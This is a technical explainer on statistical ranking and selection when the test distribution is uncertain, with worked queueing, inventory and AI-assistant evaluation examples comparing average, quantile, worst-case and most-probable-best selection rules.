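# Ranking and selection when the evaluation distribution is uncertain

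## The selection problem and its hidden assumption

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing the best of k systems when the only evidence about each is a set of noisy test runs. A system can be almost anything with measurable performance, such as a variety of grain, a drug, a staffing plan, or a piece of software. Each run yields a number that varies from run to run, and the person choosing cares about the system's mean performance, which is its long-run average. The k means are unknown. A selection procedure is a rule that determines how many runs each system gets and which system to pick from the results.

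The field grew out of farming and medicine. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) traces its central question to a 1949 paper by the statistician Edward Paulson. Statisticians then routinely tested whether several grains had the same mean yield, or several drugs the same mean effect. When a test rejected equality, the farmer or physician still had to find out which was best. In 1954, Robert Bechhofer published what was probably the first procedure for doing this. From the 1990s, computer simulation increasingly replaced field trials, and runs became easy enough to do one at a time, so a tester could drop weak systems along the way. Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same problem under the name best-arm identification.

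### How a guarantee works

Because the results are noisy, the system with the best sample average may not have the best true mean. The probability of correct selection is the chance that a procedure picks the system with the best true mean. Choosing one of the k systems at random gives a probability of 1/k, so any useful target is higher.

Selection problems have two standard settings. Under fixed confidence, the tester sets a target probability of correct selection, say 95 per cent, and tries to reach it with as few runs as possible. Under a fixed budget, the number of runs is given, and the tester divides them among the systems to make a correct selection as likely as possible. Fixed-budget procedures usually come without a numerical guarantee. According to Hong and colleagues, designers of these procedures typically prove only the weaker result that the choice converges on the true best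 system as the budget grows without limit.

When two means are almost equal, meeting a fixed-confidence target takes an impractical number of runs. Bechhofer addressed this with the indifference zone, written δ, the smallest difference in performance that the decision-maker cares to detect. The guarantee then applies only when the best system outperforms every other system by more than δ.

His procedure handles the simplest case, in which the runs of every system follow a normal distribution with the same, known standard deviation σ. Each system gets

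n = 2h²σ² / δ²

runs, rounded up, and the tester picks the highest sample average. The constant h depends on the number of systems and on the target confidence. Suppose that there are two systems, that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that a difference of 2 points is worth detecting and that the target is 95 per cent. For two systems h is 1.645, the point below which 95 per cent of a standard normal distribution lies. The formula gives 2 × 1.645² × 10² / 2² = 135.3, so each system needs 136 runs. The difference between the two sample averages then has a standard deviation of about 1.21 points. A true lead of 2 points is about 1.65 times that, and the better system comes out ahead 95 per cent of the time. Halving δ to 1 point roughly quadruples the cost, to 542 runs each. More rivals also cost more: with four systems h rises to about 2.06, and the original δ of 2 points requires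 213 runs each.

The 95 per cent is a minimum. If the true lead is 4 points, a tester using the same 136 runs will pick the better of the two systems more than 99.9 per cent of the time. *A Review of Sequential Decision Making via Simulation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls indifference-zone procedures statistically conservative because they require enough runs for the hardest case even when the actual case is easier. If the lead is smaller than δ, the guarantee no longer applies. Many decision-makers would then be content with any system within δ of the best, and the chance of getting one is called the probability of good selection. Hong and colleagues report procedures that satisfy the original guarantee but fail to guarantee good selection, even though good selection sounds like the weaker demand.

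### Best under which distribution

Bechhofer's formula has terms for the noise, the difference worth detecting, the number of alternatives and the confidence level, but none for the distribution the runs were drawn from.

Each run confronts a system with a test case: a day's worth of customers, a patient, a batch of orders. Write ξ for the test case, g_i(ξ) for the performance of system i on it, and P for the evaluation distribution, the probability distribution from which the tester draws the cases. (Simulation papers call P the input distribution or input model.) The mean performance of system i is then an expectation under P:

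μ_i(P) = E_P[g_i(ξ)]

The best system is the one with the best mean μ_i(P). If P changes, all k means move, usually by different amounts, so their order can change.

A guarantee of correct selection is therefore always relative to some P, and the classical theory assumes that the tester has the right one. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection*, describe this as an implicit assumption of the classical procedures and add that the true distribution is usually unknown in practice. Fan, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best*, had already objected that most work on selection assumes a known and fixed distribution, which is rarely the case in real applications.

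Without that assumption, a tester can miss the best system in two ways. *Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (Wu and Zhou, 2019) defines the best system as the one with the highest expected performance under the correct distribution. The tester can miss it through sampling error, which comes from running finitely many tests under a given distribution, or through input uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the correct distribution. More tests reduce sampling error, but only information about the world reduces input uncertainty, so a 95 per cent guarantee can fail under a wrong P however many tests the tester runs.

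He and Song, in *Introductory Tutorial*, consider a business with a single server that must decide how many customers to admit at once, from 5 to 11. Each served customer pays a fee, and each minute of waiting costs the business money, so extra capacity brings in revenue but lengthens the queue. The most profitable capacity depends on the arrival rate and the mean service time. When these are 1.1 and 1.4, the best capacity is 6. When arrivals are slower and service is quicker, waiting costs less, and a capacity of 11 earns more than a capacity of 5. If the owner estimates the two parameters from records, and the estimates fall in a region where a different capacity is optimal, the owner will choose the wrong capacity even after solving the optimisation problem perfectly.

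In the example, however, an error in the estimate does not harm the choice as long as the estimate still falls in the region where 6 is optimal. He and Song point out that selecting a system requires only the right ordering, which can stay correct despite errors that would make a forecast of any one system's performance inaccurate.

### Three ways of being wrong about P

Some variation is part of P and gives no reason to doubt P. *Input Model Uncertainty* (Henderson, 2003) uses two shops to distinguish such variation from uncertainty about P itself. At a bakery, the customer arrival rate varies from day to day according to a known distribution. At a wine store, the rate is the same every day but the owner does not know it, and the owner's uncertainty about it follows the same distribution as the bakery's rates. Both owners want enough staff that, over the long run, 90 per cent of customers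 wait a minute or less. The mathematics looks identical, but Henderson argues that the problems are different. Averaging over the rates gives the bakery's actual long-run performance because all of them will occur there, whereas only one will ever occur at the wine store.

Being wrong about P is the wine store's predicament, and it comes in three forms.

The mildest case is a badly estimated parameter, where the tester has the right kind of distribution but the wrong numbers in it because the data are finite. The resulting errors can be surprisingly large. In *Tutorial*, Barton (2012) considered a queue with room for 20 customers and a true average of about 3.8 present. He estimated the mean time between arrivals and the mean service time from 500 observations each, then simulated the queue with those estimates. Over 1,000 repetitions, more than a quarter of the estimates of the average number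 present were off by more than 25 per cent, even though the simulations were long enough to have practically no sampling error of their own.

A simpler queue from Henderson shows the mechanism. If a server can handle 10 customers an hour and 9 arrive, queueing theory puts the average time in the system at 1/(10 − 9), or one hour. If the owner estimates the arrival rate from 324 observed gaps between customers, the standard error is 9/√324, or half a customer an hour. An estimate one standard error too low gives an average time of 40 minutes, and an estimate one standard error too high gives two hours. Henderson concedes that a heavily loaded queue is an extreme case. These are also errors in a single system's figure, and they would leave the ranking unchanged if every candidate's figure shifted by the same amount, but nothing ensures that. Henderson cares about the problem mainly because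 these errors affect decisions, as when an owner who underestimates arrivals hires too few staff.

Choosing the wrong family of distributions is a more serious error. Henderson calls this model uncertainty and the previous case parameter uncertainty. Fan and colleagues encountered it at a large Chinese hospital, where no surgeon had performed more than 138 operations of the type in question during 2014. They ran goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether data could plausibly have come from a given distribution, and could reject neither the gamma nor the lognormal family for the durations of these operations. The two families can be similar over the range of the data but differ in the tail, where the lognormal gives far more weight to very long operations. The behaviour of a queue depends critically on that tail.

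Extra data helps less with the choice of family than with parameters. He and Song explain that if the tester chooses the wrong family, some error will remain however large the sample. A larger sample does make the tests more likely to reject that family. The tester can also avoid choosing a family by drawing test cases from the observed data. As the data accumulate, their distribution approaches the true one, provided that the observations are independent draws from the distribution the system will face.

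This proviso fails when the future differs from the data. Ghosh and Lam (2015), in *Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation*, attribute the inaccuracy of fitted models partly to changes in the real world over time and partly to gaps in the modeller's knowledge. Their main concern is systems and policies still being tested, for which there is little past experience. Much of the literature excludes this error from the start. Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014), in *Advanced Tutorial*, consider only distributions fitted to representative samples of real-world data, and Barton says that his methods cover only the errors that arise from finite samples. The restriction makes the mathematics tractable, but it excludes the only one of the three errors that a bigger sample from the same source does not reduce, since more data only makes the estimate more precise about a distribution that no longer applies.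 Sometimes the decision itself causes the change. A seller who raises a price based on last month's demand will face a different demand next month, a case that He and Song mention and set aside.

### Four systems and three usage mixes

The same terms apply to AI evaluation. The system is a model, or a model with particular instructions, tools and safety filters. A run is one prompt, answered and graded, or one attempted attack. P is the mix of prompts in the test or, in security testing, the threat model, which describes who attacks the system and with what access, skill and number of attempts. The score on a benchmark is μ_i(P) for the benchmark's own P, but the buyer cares about the deployment distribution, the cases that the chosen system will meet in use. All three errors can occur here too. A developer who estimates the share of medical questions from a few hundred logged conversations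 may get the share wrong. A developer who tests with single questions has something like the wrong family if people will hold long conversations with the product. Users may also change their habits after the release.

Suppose a company must choose among four AI assistants, A to D, and considers three usage mixes plausible. Each weight is the probability the company assigns to that mix being the true one. Like the wine store's owner, the company will face only one of them. The entries are true failure rates in per cent, so lower is better and there is no sampling error.

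| System | P1 (weight 0.40) | P2 (weight 0.35) | P3 (weight 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 |

System A ranks first and C last under P1, but they swap places under P2 and P3. B and D also change order, with B ahead under P1 and P2 and D ahead under P3. Neither B nor D ranks first under any mix, but either could be a sensible choice under a rule that averages over the mixes or guards against the worst of them.

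A company that wants a single test set will naturally build it from P1, the most likely mix, and then pick A. With 500 prompts from P1 for each system, A has the fewest failures more than 95% of the time, and each of those selections is correct by the classical definition. If the company had drawn enough prompts from P2 or P3 instead, it would have picked C.

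## Why more test runs cannot repair a wrong distribution

If the company had tested each assistant on 5,000 prompts from P1 instead of 500, it would have become more confident in A but still not known which mix of prompts its users will send. A tester who estimates the distribution from sound data faces a milder form of this problem and can calculate its size.

### Two sources of variance

Suppose the tester knows which family the true distribution belongs to but must estimate one of its parameters, θ, from N observations of the real world. The tester then runs system i n times under the estimated distribution and averages the results. For large samples, the variance of that average is approximately

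Var(average for system i) ≈ s_i² v / N + σ_i² / n

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of a single run, s_i is the rate at which the system's mean changes with θ, and v/N is the variance of the estimate of θ. *Data-Driven Ranking and Selection Under Input Uncertainty* (Wu, Wang and Zhou, 2022) credits the result to a 1997 paper by Cheng and Holland.

The second term is sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as the number of runs, n, grows. The first term is input uncertainty, which does not depend on n. In Henderson's heavily loaded queue, the average time in the system rises by about one hour for each extra customer per hour. If the estimated arrival rate has a standard error of half a customer per hour, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of about half an hour, however long the owner simulates. The formula treats the relationship between arrival rate and average time as a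 straight line, which is a crude approximation for such a busy queue.

In most applications, raising n is easier than collecting more data. An analyst can leave a computer running overnight but cannot increase the number of past customers. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a ride-hailing company that has just received permission to serve an airport has no record of how many riders and drivers turn up there. Song and Nelson, in *Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation*, mention relief logistics after a natural disaster, where planners may have to decide before they can collect more data. Wu and Zhou show that if the number of runs grows much faster than the amount of data, the first term eventually makes up nearly all of the variance.

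A selection depends on the difference between two systems, and Wu and Zhou derive the corresponding formula:

Var(estimated lead of i over j) ≈ (s_i − s_j)² v / N + σ_i² / n_i + σ_j² / n_j

What counts in the first term is the difference between the two sensitivities, since an error that moves both systems equally cancels out.

### The perturbation region

As in He and Song's example, an error in θ leads to a wrong choice only if it changes which system comes first. Wu and Zhou call the set of parameter values that do this the perturbation region. If b is the system that is best under the true parameter, the region is

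{ θ : μ_b(θ) < μ_i(θ) for at least one other system i }

Take two AI assistants with different strengths. On coding prompts A scores 6 points higher than B on average, and on all other prompts it scores 5 points lower. If a share p of the prompts concerns code, A's lead is

6p − 5(1 − p) = 11p − 5

points. The true share is 50 per cent, so A leads by half a point and is the better choice. The lead disappears at p = 5/11, or about 45.5 per cent, and every share below that belongs to the perturbation region.

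The company estimates the share from logged prompts. With 100 logged prompts, the estimate falls in the region if 45 or fewer concern code. The chance of this is about 18 per cent, the same as getting 45 or fewer heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. With 1,000 logged prompts, the estimate falls in the region if 454 or fewer concern code, and the chance is about 0.2 per cent.

The next table adds sampling error. It assumes that each assistant's score on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the company draws its test prompts in the proportions it has estimated. Each entry is the approximate chance, in per cent, that the company chooses A.

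| Test runs per assistant | Share known exactly | Share estimated from 1,000 logs | Share estimated from 100 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 85 | 76 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 | 99 | 81 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 99.8 | 82 |

The quality of the logs hardly matters with 100 runs, because sampling error is much larger than any other error, but it is nearly all that matters with 10,000. A company with 100 logs gains about one percentage point by going from 10,000 runs to an unlimited number.

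These figures average over lucky and unlucky logs, and for a company with unlucky ones, more testing makes the choice worse. Suppose that 40 of the 100 logged prompts concern code. Under that mix, B leads by 0.6 points. With 100 runs per assistant, sampling error gives the company a 34 per cent chance of picking A, the right choice. With 1,000 runs the chance is 9 per cent, and with 10,000 it is about one in 100,000. Wu and Zhou make the same point in general terms: once the estimated distribution is in the region that favours the wrong system, more simulation makes the right choice less likely. The company would also be justified in its confidence by classical standards, since its procedure has found the best system for a 40 per cent share of code prompts.

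Wu and Zhou split the probability of correct selection accordingly:

P(correct) = P(correct | estimate inside region) × P(inside) + P(correct | estimate outside region) × P(outside)

As the runs accumulate, the first conditional probability falls to zero and the second rises to one. This leaves only the probability that the estimate falls outside the region, which is the 82 per cent in the bottom row of the table.

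The probability of choosing the better system can be much lower if the logs come from people who don't represent its future users. Suppose the company took its logs from early testers, and only 40 per cent of the prompts these testers write concern code. With 100 logs and unlimited test runs, the company would choose B, the worse system, about 87 per cent of the time, so it would do better choosing at random. With 1,000 logs from the same testers, it would almost always choose B. The variance formula contains no term for this error because it assumes that the observations come from the distribution the system will face.

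How likely an estimate is to fall in the region depends on the problem. In one of Wu and Zhou's examples, a factory chooses the level to which it refills its stock, from 1 to 20. Monthly demand follows an exponential distribution with a true mean of 1, and the best level is 5. The best level would be 4 if the mean were 0.9 and 6 if the mean were 1.1. An estimate of the mean from 100 observations has a standard error of 0.1, so it is off by that much or more in about a third of samples.

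Song and Nelson compare four restocking policies for a shop with a true average demand of 26 units a day. The second policy is cheapest if average demand is 25, 26 or 27, but the first is cheapest at 24 and the third at 28. If daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, as they assume, an estimate of the average from ten days of records is off by 2 or more units over a fifth of the time. The fourth policy is not the cheapest at any of these values, so the shop can discard it without knowing average demand precisely.

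Wu and Zhou also tested a standard procedure on the factory problem. The procedure works in stages and eliminates a level once its upper confidence limit falls below another level's lower limit. With a target of 95 per cent and no allowance for input uncertainty, it selected the best level only about 86 per cent of the time, even though each stage added 100 demand observations and 100 runs per level. The confidence limits were too narrow because they allowed for the noise in the runs but not for the error in the demand estimate. In one trial that Wu and Zhou plot, such limits, combined with misleading early estimates, would have led the factory to judge level 4 better than level 5.

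### A correction that aims at a different target

A cautious tester might keep several candidates instead of naming one. Subset selection, which dates from the same decade as Bechhofer's procedure, produces a set of systems meant to contain the best with a chosen probability. A system stays in the set unless some rival's sample average beats its own by more than a margin. When all systems get n runs, the margin between systems i and j is

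t × √(S_i²/n + S_j²/n)

where S_i and S_j are the sample standard deviations and t is a constant set by the target probability, the number of systems and the number of runs. The margin allows for sampling error and nothing else, so it shrinks as n grows.

Corlu and Biller (2015), in *Subset Selection for Simulations Accounting for Input Uncertainty*, tested this rule on 40 inventory systems, each stocking two items. They measured performance as the probability of meeting the demand for both items in full, which fell in equal steps of about 0.01 from 0.98 for the best system to 0.58 for the worst. Demand was normally distributed, but the tester had to estimate its mean and standard deviation from 10 or 30 past observations. Corlu and Biller repeated each experiment 1,000 times, with a target of a 90 per cent chance that the subset would contain the best system.

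The experiment compared the standard rule with a corrected one. Under the corrected rule, the tester draws many plausible sets of demand parameters for each system instead of using a single estimate, runs the simulation n times under each set and averages all the results. The table gives the proportion of subsets that contained the best system, with the average subset size in brackets.

| Past observations | Runs (n) | Standard rule | Corrected rule |
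|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.748 (2.5) | 0.785 (1.2) |
| 10 | 30 | 0.618 (1.6) | 0.700 (1.2) |
| 10 | 100 | 0.588 (1.3) | 0.674 (1.2) |
| 30 | 10 | 0.938 (2.3) | 0.792 (1.1) |
| 30 | 30 | 0.912 (1.5) | 0.798 (1.1) |
| 30 | 100 | 0.808 (1.3) | 0.813 (1.1) |

With 10 observations and the standard rule, raising the number of runs from 10 to 100 lowers the chance of keeping the best system from 0.748 to 0.588. The subset also shrinks from 2.5 systems to 1.3, which makes the less reliable result look more decisive.

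The corrected rule does better than the standard rule in all three rows with 10 observations, though it never reaches 90 per cent. With 30 observations, it does clearly worse at 10 and 30 runs and about the same at 100. It is also much slower, taking about 17 minutes with 10 observations and 10 runs, compared with 2.5 seconds for the standard rule.

The reason for the missed target lies in what the corrected rule averages. If the computer draws R sets of parameters for a system and runs the simulation n times under each, the variance of the overall average is

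τ²/R + σ²/(Rn)

where τ² is the variance that comes from not knowing the parameters. Both terms vanish as R grows. But the draws come from a computer and contain no new information about demand, so they cannot reduce the tester's ignorance of it. They only pin down each system's average performance over the parameter values that the data leave plausible. Song and Nelson point out that this average generally differs from the system's performance under the true distribution, that the system with the best average may therefore not be the true best, and that the discrepancy grows as the data get scarcer. With enough computing the subset can shrink to a single system even when input uncertainty is large.

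Averaging over the plausible shares would not change the choice for the company with the coding prompts either. A's lead is linear in p, so its average over those shares equals its lead at the average share. If that average is 40 per cent, as estimated from the company's logs, the company will still choose B.

This accounts for the shortfall from 90 per cent but not for the standard rule's advantage with 30 observations, which Corlu and Biller leave unexplained. The subset sizes suggest that the standard rule does better because its margin is wide when runs are few. The margin is wide to allow for large sampling error, but it also happens to cover much of the error in the demand estimates. At 10 runs the standard rule keeps 2.3 systems on average and the corrected rule only 1.1. By 100 runs most of this accidental protection has gone, and the two rules perform about equally.

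Corlu and Biller argue for the correction partly on the grounds of precision. With 10 observations and 10 runs, the corrected rule returned a subset containing only the best system 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.8 per cent for the standard rule. This helps someone who must choose a single system, but it is less useful to someone who wanted a shortlist with a 90 per cent guarantee.

### What happens to the indifference zone

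Enough runs will secure Bechhofer's guarantee for any δ, however small. This is no longer true when the tester has to estimate the distribution. Hong and colleagues report that Song, Nelson and Hong (2015) found that a straightforward use of indifference-zone procedures may fail to deliver the promised probability of correct selection. According to Wu and Zhou's *Fixed Confidence Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (2019), both this study and a 2013 paper by Corlu and Biller found that keeping the guarantee requires a larger δ.

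According to Song and Nelson, the smallest workable δ is greater than zero and rises with input uncertainty. For any smaller δ, the probability of correct selection has an upper bound less than 1, so the tester may miss the target even with infinitely many runs.

The two assistants show how this comes about. With 100 logs, the input term in the variance of A's estimated lead is 11² × 0.25 / 100 = 0.3025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.55 points. Adding this term, written V, to Bechhofer's calculation for two systems gives

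n = 2σ² / (δ²/h² − V)

If V is zero, this is his original formula. With σ = 10 and a 95 per cent target, as before, the number of runs per assistant changes as follows.

| δ (points) | Runs if the share is known | Runs with 100 logs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 136 | 171 |
| 1 | 542 | about 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 669 | impossible |

Uncertainty about the share increases the number of runs needed by about a quarter at δ = 2 and multiplies it by more than five at δ = 1. The denominator reaches zero at about 0.9 points, and no number of runs is enough for any smaller δ. A's true lead of half a point is well below that limit. With 1,000 logs, the limit falls to about 0.3 points, and a 95 per cent guarantee for a half-point lead becomes possible.

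The calculation is this easy only because the example specifies how each assistant's score depends on the coding share. A real tester would have to estimate that dependence too, which is why Song and Nelson call the lower bound on δ unknown. If the tester picks a δ below that bound, the classical formula still returns a number of runs, with no indication that δ is too small.

Song, Nelson and Hong proposed an adjustment that aims to guarantee an average probability of correct selection. Hong and colleagues note that even this average guarantee cannot be achieved for some configurations of the competing systems.

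Indifference-zone procedures can also be too cautious. When the distribution is known, allowing for the hardest case only requires extra runs. Under input uncertainty, Song and Nelson warn, it can lead the tester to wrongly conclude that no guarantee is possible. A company with 100 logs that insists on δ = 0.5 would have to give up on a 95 per cent guarantee. But if the true coding share were 7/11, A would lead by 2 points, and the share estimated from 100 logs would fall on the correct side of 5/11 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

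## Choosing with weights on the plausible distributions

A company that picks A after testing only on P1 ignores the 60 per cent probability it assigns to the other two mixes. Bayesian methods use all the weights. They start from a prior, a set of weights that represents the tester's beliefs before seeing data. The tester updates the weights as data come in, then uses a rule to make a choice based on them.

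The updating follows Bayes' rule. If w_j is the prior weight on P_j and L_j is the probability of the observed data under P_j, the posterior weight on P_j is

w_j L_j / (w_1 L_1 + … + w_m L_m)

Suppose coding prompts make up 20 per cent of P1, 40 per cent of P2 and 60 per cent of P3, and a pilot collects 20 prompts, 8 of them coding prompts. This result is about eight times as probable under P2 as under P1, and about five times as probable as under P3. The pilot therefore changes the weights on P1, P2 and P3 from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.11, 0.78 and 0.11.

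Weights can also account for doubt about the family of distributions. Zouaoui and Wilson (2001), in *Accounting for Input Model and Parameter Uncertainty in Simulation*, assign a prior probability to each candidate family and a prior to the parameters within it. Corlu and Biller point out that a tester can instead use non-Bayesian weights based on the sampling distribution of the estimates, which describes how they would vary from one data set to another.

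Several rules can be applied to the same weights and lead to different choices, so the weights alone do not determine the choice. The comparison below uses the earlier weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 as the company's final ones.

### The best average

The simplest rule scores each system by its weighted average performance:

w_1 μ_i(P1) + w_2 μ_i(P2) + w_3 μ_i(P3)

B's weighted average is 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 7 = 5.10 per cent. D averages 6.00, C 6.65 and A 6.95, so the company picks B.

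In a simulation, the tester usually has to estimate such averages. *Input Distribution Selection for Simulation Experiments* (Chick, 2001) gives an algorithm that draws a distribution and its parameters from the posterior before each run. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian model averaging. The version in *Subjective Probability and Bayesian Methodology* (Chick, 2005) makes several runs under each draw, as does Corlu and Biller's corrected rule.

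Testing at one typical value saves effort but can lead to the wrong choice, and the company makes this mistake when it tests only on P1. In *Bayesian Simulation Optimization with Input Uncertainty*, Pearce and Branke (2017) look for the design with the best average performance over a distribution of inputs, which might come from pooling the opinions of several experts. In their artificial test problem, the design and the input each ranged from 0 to 100, and the tester had 100 runs. In one version, larger inputs were more likely, so the most likely input was 100 and the mean was about 67. Testing only at the mean input, or only at the most likely one, led to the wrong design, and further runs did not correct it. Testing only at the most likely input produced a worse design than methods using the whole distribution had found after their first ten runs.

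### One mixed test set

The company does not need Chick's algorithm, because a failure rate is a mean over single prompts. For any performance measure of this kind,

w_1 E_P1[g_i(ξ)] + w_2 E_P2[g_i(ξ)] + w_3 E_P3[g_i(ξ)] = E_Q[g_i(ξ)]

where Q is the mixture of the three distributions in proportion to their weights. The company can therefore build one test set, taking 40 per cent of the prompts from P1, 35 per cent from P2 and 25 per cent from P3. B fails on 5.1 per cent of the prompts in it. This is now an ordinary selection problem with a known distribution, and Bechhofer's guarantee holds in full, relative to Q.

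The uncertainty no longer affects the choice. A company in the position of Henderson's bakery, certain to receive all three kinds of traffic in these proportions, would use the same test set and also pick B.

The equation holds only if each score depends on a single draw from the distribution. In a queue, one run uses many draws, all from the same unknown distribution. Take Henderson's server, who can handle 10 customers an hour, and suppose the arrival rate is equally likely to be 8 or 9.5 an hour. The average time in the system is 30 minutes at the lower rate and two hours at the higher one, so the average over the two is 75 minutes. A tester might instead pick one of the two distributions at random for each gap between arrivals. Busy and quiet stretches then partly cancel within a run, and the average time is only about 46 minutes. An owner who relied on that figure would wrongly choose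 this server over an alternative that always takes an hour. Chick's algorithm avoids the error by drawing one rate for each run.

The same problem arises with AI assistants if customers care about whole jobs. Suppose a job takes 40 prompts and succeeds only if none of them fails, all the prompts in a job come from the same mix, and failures within a mix are independent. A then completes 45 per cent of jobs under P1, 2 per cent under P2 and fewer than 1 per cent under P3, for a weighted average of 19 per cent. B averages 14 per cent, so A is now the better choice. If the company instead simulated jobs by drawing each prompt separately from the mixed test set, it would find that A completes 6 per cent and B 12 per cent, and would pick B.

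### Weighing the bad outcomes more heavily

An average lets good performance under one mix make up for bad performance under another. A cautious company may not accept that exchange. He and Song write the alternatives as one formula, in which the decision-maker picks the system with the best value of

ρ[μ_i(P)]

Here ρ summarizes how the system's mean performance varies over the posterior, and the choice of ρ reflects how much risk the decision-maker will take. If ρ is the expectation, the score is the average over the posterior. If ρ is a quantile, the score is the failure rate that the system stays at or below with a chosen probability. If ρ is conditional value at risk, the score is the mean over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst quarter by weight.

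| System | Average | 70 per cent quantile | Mean over the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.95 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 5.10 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 6.65 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 6.00 | 6 | 6 |

The company would pick B by the 70 per cent quantile but D by the 80 per cent quantile, because B's score rises to 7 at that level. A more serious weakness, which He and Song mention, is that a quantile does not depend on how bad performance gets beyond it. If B failed on 50 per cent of prompts under P3 instead of 7 per cent, its 70 per cent quantile would still be 5 and the company would still pick it, even though its mean over the worst quarter would rise to 50.

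The company picks D if it ranks by the mean over the worst quarter of the posterior. D beats B only under P3, by one point, while B beats D by two points under P1 and by one under P2. By choosing D, the company gives up 0.9 points on average to avoid a one-point loss that has a 25 per cent chance of happening. The choice also depends on how much of the posterior the company counts as the bad tail. D scores best when the tail holds less than half of the weight, and B scores best when it holds more. As the tail shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches the worst-case rule, which counts only the least favourable mix.

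These measures also take more testing than an average does, because the company needs a separate failure rate for each of the 12 scenarios, so a single mixed test set no longer works. They also protect only against uncertainty about the mix. D still fails on 6 prompts in every 100, whichever mix turns out to be true.

### The system most likely to be best

Kim, Kim and Song (2022), in *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, propose choosing the system with the highest probability of being best. The definition nests one selection problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the best system, b(j), under each plausible distribution P_j. The outer problem is to add up the weights of the distributions under which each system wins:

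preference probability of system i = sum of w_j over all j with b(j) = i

The most probable best is the system with the largest preference probability, which is the total weight of the distributions under which it wins. A wins under P1, so its preference probability is 0.40. C wins under P2 and P3, so it has 0.60, and the company picks C. B and D have zero.

Medical researchers already used the idea to report how likely each treatment is to be the most cost-effective. Kim and colleagues explain that it is equivalent to assigning a utility of 1 to choosing the best system and 0 to choosing any other. The average rule corresponds to a loss that grows with the shortfall from the best system. Hong and colleagues draw the same contrast within classical selection, between the probability of correct selection and the expected opportunity cost, the average amount lost by not choosing the best system.

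Whether C is a sensible choice depends on which of these losses the company bears. C wins narrowly, beating B by one point under P2 and two under P3. When it loses, it fails on 10 per cent of prompts, compared with 2 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B. Its average shortfall from the best system is 3.2 points, compared with 1.65 for B.

Kim and colleagues note a connection with quantiles that explains this. C's shortfall is zero with probability 0.60, so a company that ranked the systems by the 60 per cent quantile of their shortfall would also pick C. At the 70 per cent quantile, C's shortfall is 8 points and B's is the lowest, at 2. Selecting the most probable best therefore has the same weakness as using a quantile, because the size of a loss does not affect the choice.

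The most probable best can also change when a near-duplicate enters the comparison. Suppose a supplier offers a variant of C that fails on 10 per cent of prompts under P1, 3.9 per cent under P2 and 5.1 per cent under P3. The variant wins under P2, which has weight 0.35, and the original wins under P3, which has weight 0.25. A, which wins under P1 with weight 0.40, becomes the most probable best, although it has the worst average and its results have not changed. A new candidate can never reorder the existing ones under the average rule, because each system's score depends only on its own results.

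The rule makes more sense when the reward depends on coming first. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated firm that must launch one of seven products against four competitors and wants the largest share of market revenue. A survey shows how 100 consumers value features and price, but their sensitivity to price may change before the launch. General Motors, for example, decides the content of its vehicles four years ahead. Price sensitivity can take 20 values, each with a known weight. The table shows which product comes first by each criterion.

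| Product | Price | Preference probability | Average market share | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210 | 0.440 | 24.3% | 5,095 |
| 4 | 420 | 0.140 | 23.2% | 5,802 |
| 7 | 300 | 0.231 | 24.7% | 5,717 |

Product 3, the cheapest, is the most likely to be best because it does well when consumers become more sensitive to price. Choosing it instead of Product 7 lowers average share by only 0.4 percentage points, far less than choosing C instead of B does. But Product 3 brings in 12 per cent less revenue than Product 4. Kim and colleagues argue that average share is hard to interpret because the size of the market changes with price sensitivity.

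They also read Product 4's low preference probability as a high probability of failing to lead the market. But the calculation compares the firm's seven products only with one another, so it shows that a different product would probably have won the firm a larger share, not that a competitor would have led the market.

### Where the runs should go

With k systems and m distributions, finding the most probable best means estimating km means. A tester need not solve all m inner problems equally well, because some mistakes matter more than others. A wrong winner under one distribution may leave the overall choice unchanged.

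Kim and colleagues take the budget as fixed and look for the division of runs that makes a wrong final choice least likely. When the budget N is large, the probability of a wrong choice shrinks roughly like e^(−RN), and the rate R depends on how the tester divides the runs. Their solution combines two quantities for each system i that is not the best under P_j. One measures how quickly the tester can rule out that i beats the true winner, b:

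G = (μ_i − μ_b)² / [2(σ_i²/a_i + σ_b²/a_b)]

Here the means and standard deviations are those under P_j, and a_i and a_b are the shares of the budget that the two systems receive under P_j. A larger gap, less noise or more runs increases G.

The other quantity, the balance weight W, is roughly the number of mistakes of this kind needed to change the final choice. Let d_i be the preference probability of the most probable best minus that of system i.

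- **Where the most probable best does not win**, a mistake hands the weight w_j to system i, so W is d_i / w_j.
- **Where it does win**, the mistake also takes w_j away from the most probable best, so W is only d_i / (2w_j). It is lower still, at d_min / w_j, if losing w_j would sooner let the closest rival catch up. Here d_min is the lead over that rival.

In both cases W is at least 1, because an upset takes at least one mistake. The recommended division makes W × G equal across all these pairs, so a scenario with a low balance weight gets more runs, other things being equal.

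In the four-system table, C leads A by 0.20 and leads B and D by 0.60. Every balance weight under P2 and P3 is 1, and a single wrong winner under either mix would put A in the lead. Under P1, mistaking B or D for the best would leave C ahead, and the balance weight is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.

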